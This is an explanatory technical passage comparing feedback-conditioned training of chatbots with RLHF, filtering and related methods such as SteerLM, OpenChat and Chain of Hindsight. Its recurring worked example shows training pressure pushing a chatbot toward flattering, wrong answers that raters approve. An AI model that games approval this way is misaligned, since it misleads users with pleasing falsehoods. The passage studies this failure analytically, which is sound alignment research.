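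Starting from RLHF, Korbak, Perez and Buckley had made the connection in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They treat the starting model as a prior, a distribution held before any evidence, and the reward as evidence about which texts people want. If rewards are never positive, $\exp(r)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that a text is acceptable. Updating the prior on "this text is acceptable" then gives the target distribution of RLHF with β = 1. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), presents RLHF and pretraining on labelled text as two ways of conditioning a language model on evidence about human preferences.

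Conditioning therefore acts like a KL penalty even though its loss has no such term, which supports Chen and colleagues' suspicion that Decision Transformer didn't need one. However, conditioning keeps the chatbot close to the labelled data, whereas RLHF keeps it close to the model it started from. The two are exactly equivalent only if that starting model generated the labelled answers. If the answers came from several older chatbots, the base distribution is a mixture of their outputs, including their flaws.

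The two methods can also miss the shared optimum in different ways. Next-token training minimises the divergence KL(target ‖ model), so the loss is very high if the model gives almost no probability to answers that people approved. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ target), which mainly penalises the model for producing answers that are rare in the target. A model that can't match the target exactly will therefore tend to learn a distribution that is too broad under next-token training and too narrow under reinforcement learning.

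### Stronger pressure from RLHF

Standard RLHF usually pushes harder than this, depending on β and on the scale of the reward. For any reward $r$ and any β, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof for general β. With $r=\log a$ and β = 1, the exponential turns back into $a$ and the formula is the one from Bayes' rule.

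The next table applies both formulas to the three answers. For RLHF, the reward is the approval rate itself.

| Method | Blunt, correct | Clear, correct | Flattering, wrong | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Conditioning on "good" | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| RLHF with β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| RLHF with β = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

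With β = 0.1, the RLHF model gets far more approval than the conditioned model and gives the wrong answer 94% of the time. With β = 1, it flatters less than the conditioned model. Conditioning is therefore milder than RLHF only for some values of β. The ratings determine the strength of conditioning, whereas a developer can adjust the strength of RLHF by changing β. The values of β in the table can't be compared with those of real systems, because their reward models don't usually output approval rates.

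The implicit reward in conditioning is the logarithm of the approval rate, so conditioning does more to suppress unpopular answers than to favour the most popular ones. Raising approval from 20% to 50% adds 0.92 to this reward, while raising it from 50% to 90% adds only 0.59. If the reward were the approval rate itself, the second increase would add more than the first, 0.4 against 0.3.

Without the penalty, the optimum is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, which in the example means constant flattery. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that this collapse would be a fault even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should produce varied text and its probabilities should reflect its uncertainty.

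Real training may stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the chatbot has moved a set distance from its starting point. The RLHF formula therefore describes the endpoint that training moves toward, and a developer who stops early will get a milder chatbot than the table suggests.

### The same target as filtering

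Filtered fine-tuning would train on only the 360 approved answers, with no token in front of them. Those answers are still 33% blunt, 42% clear and 25% flattering. With unlimited data and a perfect network, filtering and conditioning on "good" would therefore produce identical chatbots.

A developer could sample from this distribution without further training by using rejection sampling. The system would draw answers from the base distribution, show each to a rater, and send the user the first one the rater approves. This takes 1/q draws on average, or about 2.8 in the example. It would be far too slow with human raters, but it shows that conditioning on "good" only selects approved answers from the base distribution.

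Any advantage from keeping the 640 disapproved answers must therefore come from generalisation, meaning that the network learns something from them that helps it produce approved ones. Besides grammar and facts, they provide a contrast. The base distribution is a mixture of approved and disapproved answers,

$$p_0(y)=q\,p(y\mid\text{good})+(1-q)\,p(y\mid\text{bad}),$$

so a model that knows the overall mix and what people reject can work out what they accept. This helps most when approved examples are scarce. For a hard question with no approved answer in the log, filtering leaves nothing to learn from, while conditioning can at least show the network some answers to avoid.

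Brandfonbrener and colleagues mathematically compared conditioning with imitating only the highest-scoring examples. Conditioning uses the whole dataset, while imitating the top tenth discards the rest. But a conditioned network has to learn how behaviour changes with the label, which may require a larger network and cancel some of the benefit of the extra data. They expect conditioning to do better when the low-scoring examples still contain useful information.

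The evidence on whether conditioning beats filtering is mixed. Decision Transformer clearly beat filtering on Breakout but not on the robot tasks. On maths problems, Luo and colleagues got 28.8% accuracy from conditioning on written feedback and 30.4% from filtering.

### What a second round does

Suppose the developer now replaces the log with answers from the conditioned model, has the same people rate them, and trains again. The new base distribution is 0.33 for the blunt answer, 0.42 for the clear one and 0.25 for the flattering one, and its average approval rate is 0.50. Bayes' rule then gives 0.13, 0.42 and 0.45. Average approval rises to 0.64, and the chatbot is now wrong nearly half the time.

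The clear answer stays at 42% because its approval rate of 50% equals the new average. In a third round, the average is 64%, so the clear answer falls to 33% and the flattering one rises to 63%. In later rounds, only the flattering answer, which is wrong, continues to gain.

After $n$ exact rounds, each answer's probability is proportional to $p_0(y)\,a(y)^n$. This is also the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with reward $\log a$ and β = 1/n. Two rounds are therefore equivalent to halving the one-round penalty, and ten rounds to cutting it to a tenth. A developer who repeats the process until ratings stop improving has in effect removed the penalty, even if each round was mild.

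The same compounding affects any property that the label favours. When Luo and colleagues ran repeated rounds with feedback that praised concise answers, the responses kept getting shorter. Quark keeps old responses in its pool, so its mix changes less abruptly than in this calculation.

### A limit on each round

An approval rate can't exceed 1. From the first formula it follows that

$$\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{good})}{p_0(y\mid x)}=\frac{p(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{q(x)}\le\frac{1}{q(x)}.$$

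One round therefore makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as before. In the example, this limit is 2.8, and the flattering answer becomes 2.5 times as likely. The limit also applies to harms that nobody has measured. If $c(y) \ge 0$ is the amount of any harm done by answer $y$, such as the damage from bad medical advice, the average harm after conditioning is at most 1/q times the average before.

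Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proved a similar limit for a design she called the quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by how useful it expects them to be, then picks at random from the top few percent. Taylor intended it as a safer alternative to always choosing the top-ranked action, which may be extreme and exploit a gap in the stated goal. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution if it picks from the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%.

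A model conditioned on a label for the top 10% of answers to a prompt, ranked by a fixed score, is exactly a quantilizer. Such a label gives each answer an "approval rate" of either 0 or 1, so it selects more sharply than a noisy thumbs up. In the example, a quantilizer picking from the top 36% would give the clear answer 72% of the time, the flattering one 28% and the blunt one never. Its average approval would be 0.61, compared with 0.50 for conditioning on a thumbs up, under the same cost limit of 2.8. Taylor proved that no method achieves a higher expected score under the same limit.

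However, the limit is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if the log already contains many harmful answers. It is also loosest on prompts whose answers people rarely approve. If only 2% of the answers to a difficult medical question got a thumbs up, conditioning could make an approved answer 50 times as likely.

The limit also grows with every round. It is 1/(0.36 × 0.50), or 5.6, after two rounds and 8.7 after three, while the flattering answer increases by factors of 4.5 and 6.3. In the calculation for Marks's proposal, a top-5% label makes cheating spread 20 times faster than honest work, which is as fast as the limit allows.

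A long conversation has the same effect as repeated rounds. If each reply comes independently from the three-answer distribution, three flattering replies in a row have a probability of 0.1% under the base distribution and 1.6% after conditioning, about 16 times as high. If the harm comes only from a run of flattery, for example by drawing a user into a false belief, the limit for a single reply doesn't bound it. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which raise the same problem.

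### Average answers and missing labels

Answers covered by the top label keep their relative proportions from the base model, so if nine are decent for every brilliant one, the labelled model gives a brilliant answer one time in ten. Making the label cover a narrower range raises average quality, but it also lets the labelled model move further from the base distribution.

The developer might instead ask for a score higher than any in the data. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so the distribution is undefined and the proof of equivalence with reinforcement learning does not apply. Luo and colleagues state that their optimum holds only for feedback that can occur in the training data. A network given an unfamiliar label will still produce output, and it may generalise well, but the theory does not predict what that output will be.

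Very rare labels cause a similar problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far an agent can fall short of the requested score. Part of that bound is proportional to $1/\alpha$, where α is the share of recorded attempts that reached the score. They tested this in a simple simulation of a point moving across a plane towards a goal. In one version, a penalty zone surrounded the goal, so a random path that reached the goal usually lost more in the zone than it gained. The data therefore contained almost no positive total scores, and the conditioned agents never learned to achieve one. They did well when the reward instead rose gradually as the point approached the goal.

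For a chatbot, this favours rating individual replies over whole conversations. If one reply in ten is excellent and a conversation has ten replies, only about one conversation in ten billion is excellent throughout. No log would contain enough such conversations to learn from, although it might contain thousands of excellent single replies.

### Approval by luck

Conditioning also fails to distinguish answers approved by luck from answers that deserved approval. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that translates directly to thumbs-up ratings. Suppose 10% of the answers in a log are excellent and get approval 90% of the time, while the other 90% are poor and get approval 10% of the time. Approved answers of each kind then make up 9% of the log. A model conditioned on "good" therefore gives excellent and poor answers equally often, so its approval rate is 50%, although always giving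 the excellent answer would achieve 90%.

More data doesn't help, because the model has already learned the true proportions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a gambling task in which the log contains three actions equally often. One action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. An agent asked for a reward of 1 takes the safe action two-thirds of the time and the gamble one-third, so it averages −0.17, although always taking the safe action would give it 1 every time.

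Paster and colleagues proved that a conditioned agent can reliably reach its goal only if knowing the outcome reveals nothing extra about how the environment behaved. Games with fixed rules can meet this condition, since repeating a winning sequence of moves wins again. Conversations don't meet it, because a thumbs up is partly evidence that the rater was generous. Paster and colleagues' paper gives conversation as an example of a task with this kind of randomness. The guarantee from Brandfonbrener and colleagues holds only when outcomes are nearly deterministic, but even trained raters often disagree.

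The effect is stronger over several turns. Suppose 1,000 users tell a chatbot that their printer has stopped working and rate the conversation at the end. The chatbot starts by guessing the cause in 800 conversations and by asking a clarifying question in the other 200. In each set, half the users are easily pleased and half are demanding. Easily pleased users approve of 90% of the conversations that began with a guess, and demanding users approve of 10%. Both groups approve of 80% of those that began with a question.

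The log then contains 400 approved conversations that began with a guess and 160 that began with a question. A model conditioned on "good" will therefore guess 71% of the time, and users will approve about 59% of its conversations. If it always asked, they would approve 80%. Of the 400 approved guesses, 360 came from conversations with easily pleased users, so the model has in effect learned to open as though the user were easy to please. It also has only 40 approved examples of how to continue after guessing with a demanding user, although half of its users will be demanding.

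Paster and colleagues fix this by removing luck from the label. Their method, ESPER, groups recorded attempts so that an attempt's group is independent of the environment's random events, then labels each attempt with its group's average reward. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, while ordinary conditioning on reward scored 0.80. In the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and ordinary conditioning scored 0.57.

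A chatbot developer could do something similar by asking many people to rate each answer and using the average as the label. In the printer example, the model would learn that asking a question reliably earns 80% approval. But in the three-answer example, the labels would become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and a model asked for 0.9 would give the flattering, wrong answer every time, compared with 25% of the time under noisy single ratings. Averaging removes the effect of lucky ratings, but it more strongly favours any answer that people reliably like for the wrong reasons.

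## Where the labels come from

How noisy and biased a label is depends on who or what assigns it. Developers can pay raters, collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, train a model to predict ratings, or label each response according to who or what wrote it, such as a stronger or weaker chatbot.

| Source | Cost | Noise | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Highest, since every label takes paid time | Raters disagree and use the scale differently | The raters' shared tastes and the instructions they work from |
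| Live users | Very low per label | Usually one opinion from one person | Only some users rate, and they may reward answers for being pleasant |
| Label predictor | A set of human labels, then only computing time | Low, since the same response always gets the same label | Whatever biases the raters shared, plus the predictor's own mistakes |
| Author's identity | Almost none | High, since an author's good and bad responses get the same label | The author's style |

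### Consistent ratings from people

Even yes/no labels can take a lot of work to collect. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations, each 14 to 30 turns long, with Google's chatbot of the same name. Other crowdworkers then judged whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting, with five people rating each one. A response counted as sensible, for example, if at least three of them said yes. Only sensible responses could count as specific, and only specific ones could count as interesting.

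The researchers collected safety labels from another 8,000 conversations. In some of these, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour. Three people checked each response against a list of safety objectives. A response counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of them found no violation.

Using several quality labels guards against dull answers, which a chatbot conditioned on "sensible" alone could learn to give. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a simple program that replies "I don't know" to any question and "Ok" to anything else. It scores 70% for sensibleness, more than some large dialogue models.

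Taking a majority vote among several raters reduces noise in the labels. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, at five times the cost of a single rater. Voting can't correct a mistake that most raters share.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA measured how much agreement careful rating can produce. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

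Early helpfulness ratings had a kappa of only 0.465. The team clarified the guidelines, had people review every annotation and removed unreliable raters. At least three people rated each response, with two more added if the first three disagreed strongly, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most. Raters also scored two responses to the same prompt in a row, which helped them use the scale consistently. Kappa rose to 0.706, then to 0.791 after the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still differed by more than two points. The final kappa for coherence was only 0.428.

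Part of this improvement is automatic, because keeping the closest three ratings out of five and discarding disputed responses would raise agreement even if nobody rated more carefully. The team and its contractor threw out about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters sometimes disagree because their preferences differ, not because someone misunderstood the task. The remaining labels are more consistent, but they leave out many of the answers on which people really disagree.

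The effort seems to have helped. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 was right 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The same base model reached 66.1% when trained on NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer data, which had one rater per response. However, the two datasets also differ in their prompts and response quality, so better rating may not explain the whole gap.

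A live user who clicks thumbs up or down has a real question and knows whether the answer helped, which a hired rater often has to guess. These ratings are cheap, but the developer can't screen or train users. The developer also usually can't get a second opinion from someone with the same need, so each rating contains random error that combining several people's votes would reduce.

### A model that writes and rates

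People can rate only a small share of the text that a chatbot trains on. Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to predict people's ratings so that they could label more text. The same network learned to write responses and to rate them. In the writing examples, a response follows a conversation, and the loss covers the response. In the rating examples, the name of a quality and its rating follow the response, such as "SENSIBLE 1", and the loss covers only the rating.

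When in use, LaMDA writes several candidate responses and estimates how people would rate each one. The system discards candidates whose predicted safety is too low and ranks the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible})+P(\text{specific})+P(\text{interesting}).$$

Rating costs little extra, because the network has already processed the conversation and the response and needs to process only a few more tokens.

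The researchers also used these predictions to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data down to 800,000, then fine-tuned LaMDA on those. This is filtered fine-tuning with predicted labels instead of human ones.

LaMDA isn't an approval-conditioned model, because its labels come after the response. It can predict a label for a response, but developers can't use the label to prompt it for a good response. The same data would train an approval-conditioned model if the label came before the response and the loss covered the response.

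### SteerLM

NVIDIA's SteerLM makes this change. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, started from Open Assistant, a public collection of 48,800 crowdsourced conversations with human scores for 13 attributes. They chose seven: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. They converted each score to a whole number from 0 to 9 and wrote the scores out as text, for example "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". The method then has four steps:

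1. Train a label predictor. A language model reads a prompt and a response and learns to produce the seven scores, one after another.
2. Relabel the data. The predictor's most probable scores replace the human ones in Open Assistant. The predictor also labels 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset without attribute scores.
3. Train the chatbot. A fresh copy of the base model learns to predict each response from the conversation and the scores.
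4. Resample at top quality. The chatbot writes new responses with quality set to 9 and the other scores drawn from combinations in the data. The predictor scores these responses, and the chatbot trains on them.

In step 4, the training label is the predictor's score, not the 9 that the researchers requested, so a poor response gets a low label. This is much like one round of Quark without the KL penalty.

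Dong and colleagues replaced human scores with predicted ones for two reasons. Crowdworkers make mistakes, for instance when they misread the instructions or lack the expertise to judge an answer. They also differ in strictness, so one rater's 6 may mean the same as another's 9. The predictor's input doesn't identify the rater, so it learns a scale that blends the raters' standards and applies it to every response.

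If 60% of raters would give a certain kind of answer a 7 and the other 40% a 3, human labels will put similar answers under both scores, depending on who happened to rate them. The predictor labels them all 7. This helps by removing the chance variation, much as ESPER's averaging does, but it also removes the minority's opinion. In the earlier example of three answers, a predictor that chose the more likely thumb rating would always mark the flattering, wrong answer "good" and the blunt, correct one "bad".

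### What each step added

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 single-turn prompts. GPT-4 scored each answer alongside one from ChatGPT 3.5, rating both from 1 to 10. Each version in the table uses a base model with 43 billion parameters, and its total score is given as a percentage of ChatGPT's.

| Version | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| All of Open Assistant, no labels | 79.7% |
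| With human labels | 96.2% |
| With a subset of 3,400 top-quality samples | 98.1% |
| With predicted labels | 102.7% |
| With HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| With resampling at top quality | 104.2% |

Adding human labels gave the largest gain, 16.5 points, but over a weak baseline that learned to imitate every response in Open Assistant, including the bad ones. Labels let the model separate good responses from bad, but filtering would also have kept it from imitating the bad ones. A fair test would include a model trained without labels on only the best responses, which the ablation lacks. The closest comparison is the third row, where the researchers kept the labels but trained on only the 3,400 samples with the highest human quality score. This did slightly better than training on everything, which suggests that the poor responses contributed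 little.

Dong and colleagues also point to Guanaco 65B, a larger model whose developers used only the top-rated responses from Open Assistant. It scored 102.4%, and SteerLM scored slightly higher, but the two started from different base models and SteerLM had extra data.

The gain from predicted labels is better evidence for the method. It was 4.6 points over the top-quality subset and 6.5 over the full set with human labels, while the last two steps added 1.0 and 0.5 points. Scoring the same answers repeatedly changed the results by no more than 0.2 points, but this measures GPT-4's consistency and not how much the results depend on these 80 prompts.

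The percentages also overstate SteerLM's progress a little, because GPT-4 gave ChatGPT lower scores as SteerLM improved. From the first row to the last, SteerLM's average rose from 6.6 to 8.2 points per answer, while ChatGPT's fell from 8.3 to 7.9.

Twelve volunteers with a university education and a coding background then compared SteerLM, ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco on the same 80 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means a higher expected win rate for the higher-rated model. SteerLM got 1040 and ChatGPT 981, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 59% for SteerLM. The 95% intervals, 951 to 1126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT, overlap so much that the test doesn't establish a real difference.

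Length may explain part of SteerLM's lead. Its answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT, and Dong and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers with more varied words. They think the bias was slight, because SteerLM led its closest rival by 74 Elo points with GPT-4 as judge and by 59 with human judges. But those leads were over different rivals, Guanaco in the first case and ChatGPT in the second. Against ChatGPT, SteerLM's lead fell from 116 points with GPT-4 as judge to 59 with human judges. Against Guanaco, whose answers averaged 1,648 characters, it fell only from 74 to 63. A GPT-4 preference for length would produce this pattern, although the intervals are wide enough that it could be due to chance.

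### A reward model in another role

SteerLM's label predictor does the same job as a reward model, as Dong and colleagues point out, but the chatbot takes the predictor's scores as input instead of being trained to raise them. When a paper says such a method works without a reward model, it often means only that the chatbot isn't optimised against one.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama 3 70B. They used it to label SteerLM's training data, to supply the reward for PPO, and to choose the better and worse responses for a second round of DPO.

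A chatbot trained on labelled text copies answers that the predictor overrates, but it doesn't search for ones that the predictor overrates even more. SteerLM's fourth step weakens this protection by adding the chatbot's own highly rated answers to the training data.

Conditioning also needs scores that are comparable across prompts, because a label like "quality 9" has to mean the same thing everywhere. In a reward model trained on comparisons, the zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 2 on another. This doesn't affect RLHF, which only has to choose between responses to the same prompt, but it would make the scores misleading as training labels. HelpSteer2's reward model avoids the problem by learning to predict the raters' scores, which range from 0 to 4.

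SteerLM simplifies training because the chatbot doesn't have to generate and score responses while it learns, but its claimed saving on human ratings is less certain. Dong and colleagues estimate that collecting data for SteerLM costs about a tenth as much as for RLHF, because each response needs one set of ratings, whereas RLHF needs a comparison for every pair of responses. But a rater who ranks the responses, as OpenAI's labellers did, produces all those comparisons at once. HelpSteer2 also needed an average of 3.41 raters per sample to get labels its makers trusted.

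### From SteerLM 2.0 back to RLHF

Wang and colleagues introduced SteerLM 2.0 with HelpSteer2. Unlike in the original SteerLM, the training loss accounts for whether the chatbot's own answers match the scores in its input. The training target is the distribution of responses that Bayes' rule gives for the requested scores. An SFT model without labels supplies $P(y\mid x)$, the base probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the reward model supplies $P(a\mid x,y)$, the probability that this response gets the requested scores $a$. The reward model outputs a single number for each attribute, so the researchers spread it into a probability distribution over the possible scores.

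The SteerLM chatbot then writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Each response gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{P(y_i\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y_i)}{Q'(y_i\mid x,a)},$$

where $Q'$ is the chatbot that wrote it. Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for the fact that the chatbot writes some responses more often than others. The weights for each prompt, scaled to add up to 1, give each response's share of the target. Training raises the probability of a response if this share is larger than its share under the current chatbot, and lowers it otherwise. The researchers ran two rounds.

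At this point, the chatbot trains on its own samples and the reward model affects every update, much as in RLHF. The target is the same as in RLHF with reward $\log P(a\mid x,y)$ and β = 1. The approach still doesn't try to maximize the score, but it lacks most of SteerLM's simplicity.

SteerLM 2.0 raised the score on MT Bench, a set of complex requests with follow-up questions, from 8.17 to 8.28 out of 10, the best result of any method in the study. However, the researchers also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. On the three other benchmarks, either PPO or DPO scored highest among the methods that used the reward model, and SteerLM 2.0 scored slightly below the SFT model it was meant to improve on.

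Labels helped much more when the training data varied more in quality. On Open Assistant, whose responses vary widely, SteerLM raised the MT Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 and the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 9.8 to 19.2. On a newer dataset written mostly by a strong language model, it raised MT Bench from 7.96 to 8.17 and left Arena Hard almost unchanged. This fits the theory, in which the gain from conditioning is proportional to how much approval varies between responses.

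NVIDIA has since moved towards comparisons and reinforcement learning. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added preferences between responses to the ratings. By the end of 2025, the company was training its Nemotron chatbots with RLHF. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is a language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses to the same conversation. It gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. During training, it loses reward in proportion to how far these numbers are from the human ones. NVIDIA's researchers chose this design because, in earlier work, such models had generalised better than Bradley–Terry reward models and been harder to exploit.

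The chatbot then writes 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so the reward model compares each response only with the next one, in a circle, which takes 16. A response's basic reward is the average score from its two comparisons. Human ratings on a numeric scale now train the reward model instead of appearing in the chatbot's input.

NVIDIA's 2026 models follow the same approach. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model of the same kind, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) places RLHF after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) also describes training with RLHF. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using RLHF to train a model that teaches chat skills, with the average of several rubric scores as the reward. The rubrics resemble SteerLM's list of attributes, but they are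 again used for the reward rather than for conditioning.

The growth of reinforcement learning for other purposes probably contributed to this shift. SteerLM was attractive in 2023 mainly because it avoided a complicated training setup. A company that already trains its models with reinforcement learning on coding and tool use has that setup, so avoiding it for chat saves much less work.

### Labels from the author's identity

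*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a project led from Tsinghua University, used no ratings. The researchers took about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online. They treated the roughly 6,000 with answers written by GPT-4 as expert data and the rest, with answers by GPT-3.5, as mediocre. They recorded the source in the speakers' names, such as "GPT4 User" and "GPT4 Assistant", and always gave the chatbot the GPT-4 names when it was in use.

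This label is free but crude. The researchers had GPT-4 score 128 conversations from each source, and it rated its own higher overall. But the label depends only on the source, so a poor GPT-4 answer is still labeled good and an excellent GPT-3.5 answer is labeled bad. Wang and colleagues concede that judging quality by source may be too simple. The label also covers everything else that distinguishes GPT-4's answers, including stylistic habits that nobody approved.

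Their method, C-RLFT (conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning), adds a reward to the label. GPT-4 conversations get a reward of 1 and GPT-3.5 conversations get a smaller one. The objective is the usual expected reward minus a KL penalty, but the penalty keeps the chatbot close to the labelled data instead of the pretrained model. Writing $c$ for the source and $\pi_c$ for the distribution of responses from that source, the optimum is

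$$\pi^*(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_c(y\mid x,c)\,\exp\!\big(r_c/\beta\big).$$

The reward depends only on the source, so once $c$ is fixed, the exponential is the same for every response and cancels out. In theory, the optimum is therefore the same as for plain training on labelled text.

The reward changes how much each source influences training. The exponential becomes a weight on each conversation, which the researchers set to 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. The roughly 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations then count as much as 6,400 at full weight, or about as much as the GPT-4 conversations do. A network with limited capacity therefore uses less of it to imitate GPT-3.5.

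The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and measured how often it beat older OpenAI models on three benchmarks. Language models judged the comparisons, and a tie counted as half a win. The fine-tuned model averaged 77.3%, while Meta's chat version of the same base model, trained with SFT and RLHF, averaged 74.4%. GPT-4 judged two of the benchmarks, so a chatbot that imitated GPT-4 may have had an advantage.

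The ablation includes the comparison with filtering that SteerLM's lacks. The figures are win rates in per cent.

| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Labels only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| SFT on all conversations | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| SFT on GPT-4 conversations only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 64.5 |

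Labels alone beat filtering by 9.5 points on average, so the GPT-3.5 conversations were worth keeping once the model could distinguish them from the others. Most of that advantage came from MT-bench. On Vicuna-bench, filtering beat labels alone and almost matched the full method.

Dong and colleagues also used Vicuna-bench for SteerLM's ablation. In OpenChat's results on that benchmark, filtering alone, without labels, raised the win rate from 46.3% to 84.4%. The two studies used different data and scoring, but OpenChat's result makes it quite possible that filtering would have produced much of the 16.5-point gain that Dong and colleagues attribute to labels.

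## Feedback written as sentences

OpenChat's label marks one conversation as better than another but doesn't include the reason. A developer can instead put the feedback into the input in ordinary words, such as "correct, but too long". A sentence may work better than an abstract token because it can contain more information and the model has already learned what the words mean.

### Why words might help

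A label can improve the model's predictions by at most the label's entropy, which is 0.69 nats for an evenly split thumbs up or down and 6.9 nats for 1,000 equally likely comments. However, only the part of a comment that depends on the response helps. If two reviewers describe the same flaw in different words, the difference in wording adds entropy but no information about the response.

Luo and colleagues argue that turning comments into scores discards useful detail. A score of 0.8 could describe a correct answer that rambles or a concise one full of typos. The same score can also mean different things on different tasks, since praise is much easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a hard programming one.

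Each detailed label appears in only a few examples. If 13,000 responses share 1,000 comments, each comment appears 13 times on average. A model with a separate new token for every comment would have to learn each token from about 13 examples. With comments in plain English, the model can apply what it learns from "rude" to "impolite", because it learned in pretraining that the words are related.

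A model may also be able to combine comments it has only seen separately. Luo and colleagues compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. A chatbot that has seen "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" might likewise produce good code when asked for "correct and fast", even if no response in its data received that comment. The exact formula for conditioning doesn't cover labels missing from the data, so this depends entirely on how well the network generalises.

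In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) arrange training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep. Conditioning on a comment keeps all of it, while training on preferences reduces it to a single judgment. They also point out that nobody has established when the extra detail is worth keeping.

The experiments so far give only indirect evidence about real users' comments. The feedback in the studies below came from templates or other language models, which are more consistent than real users.

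### Two answers in one text

The simplest written feedback says which of two answers is better. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts both answers to a prompt into one training text, with a short phrase before each. For example, the text might be a question, then "Bad:" and the worse answer, then "Good:" and the better one. Another template puts "You are a helpful assistant" before the better reply and "you are an unhelpful assistant" before the worse one.

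The model learns to predict the answers but not the feedback phrases. When it predicts the second answer, its input includes the first answer and the feedback on it, so it can learn how the two answers differ. To use the model, the developer supplies the prompt and the word "Good".

The two answers in a pair are often nearly the same, so the model can predict the second by copying the first. Liu and colleagues discouraged this by randomly hiding up to 5% of the earlier tokens.

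The training data came from three public sets of human comparisons, covering question answering, summaries, and the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies. Liu and colleagues used a template to turn each verdict into a phrase, so the phrases add no information about a pair beyond the verdict. If both answers in every pair come from the same model, exactly half of all answers are the better of their pair, so by the 1/q limit, conditioning on "Good" alone can at most double an answer's probability.

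The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and OPT, another open model of the time. They hired 75 people to compare the results with those of other methods. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that Chain of Hindsight won and lost, averaged over the qualities judged, and the rest were ties.

| Compared with | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost |
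|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Ordinary approval labels | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

In dialogue, Chain of Hindsight's lead over RLHF was much larger for harmlessness (40.3% to 20.9%) than for helpfulness (33.4% to 25.8%). It beat RLHF by about as much as it beat ordinary labels, which suggests the two baselines were of similar quality. Liu and colleagues say they tuned PPO to get the best results they could, but they built the RLHF baseline themselves, and Korbak and colleagues had found it hard to make reinforcement learning competitive in their experiments.

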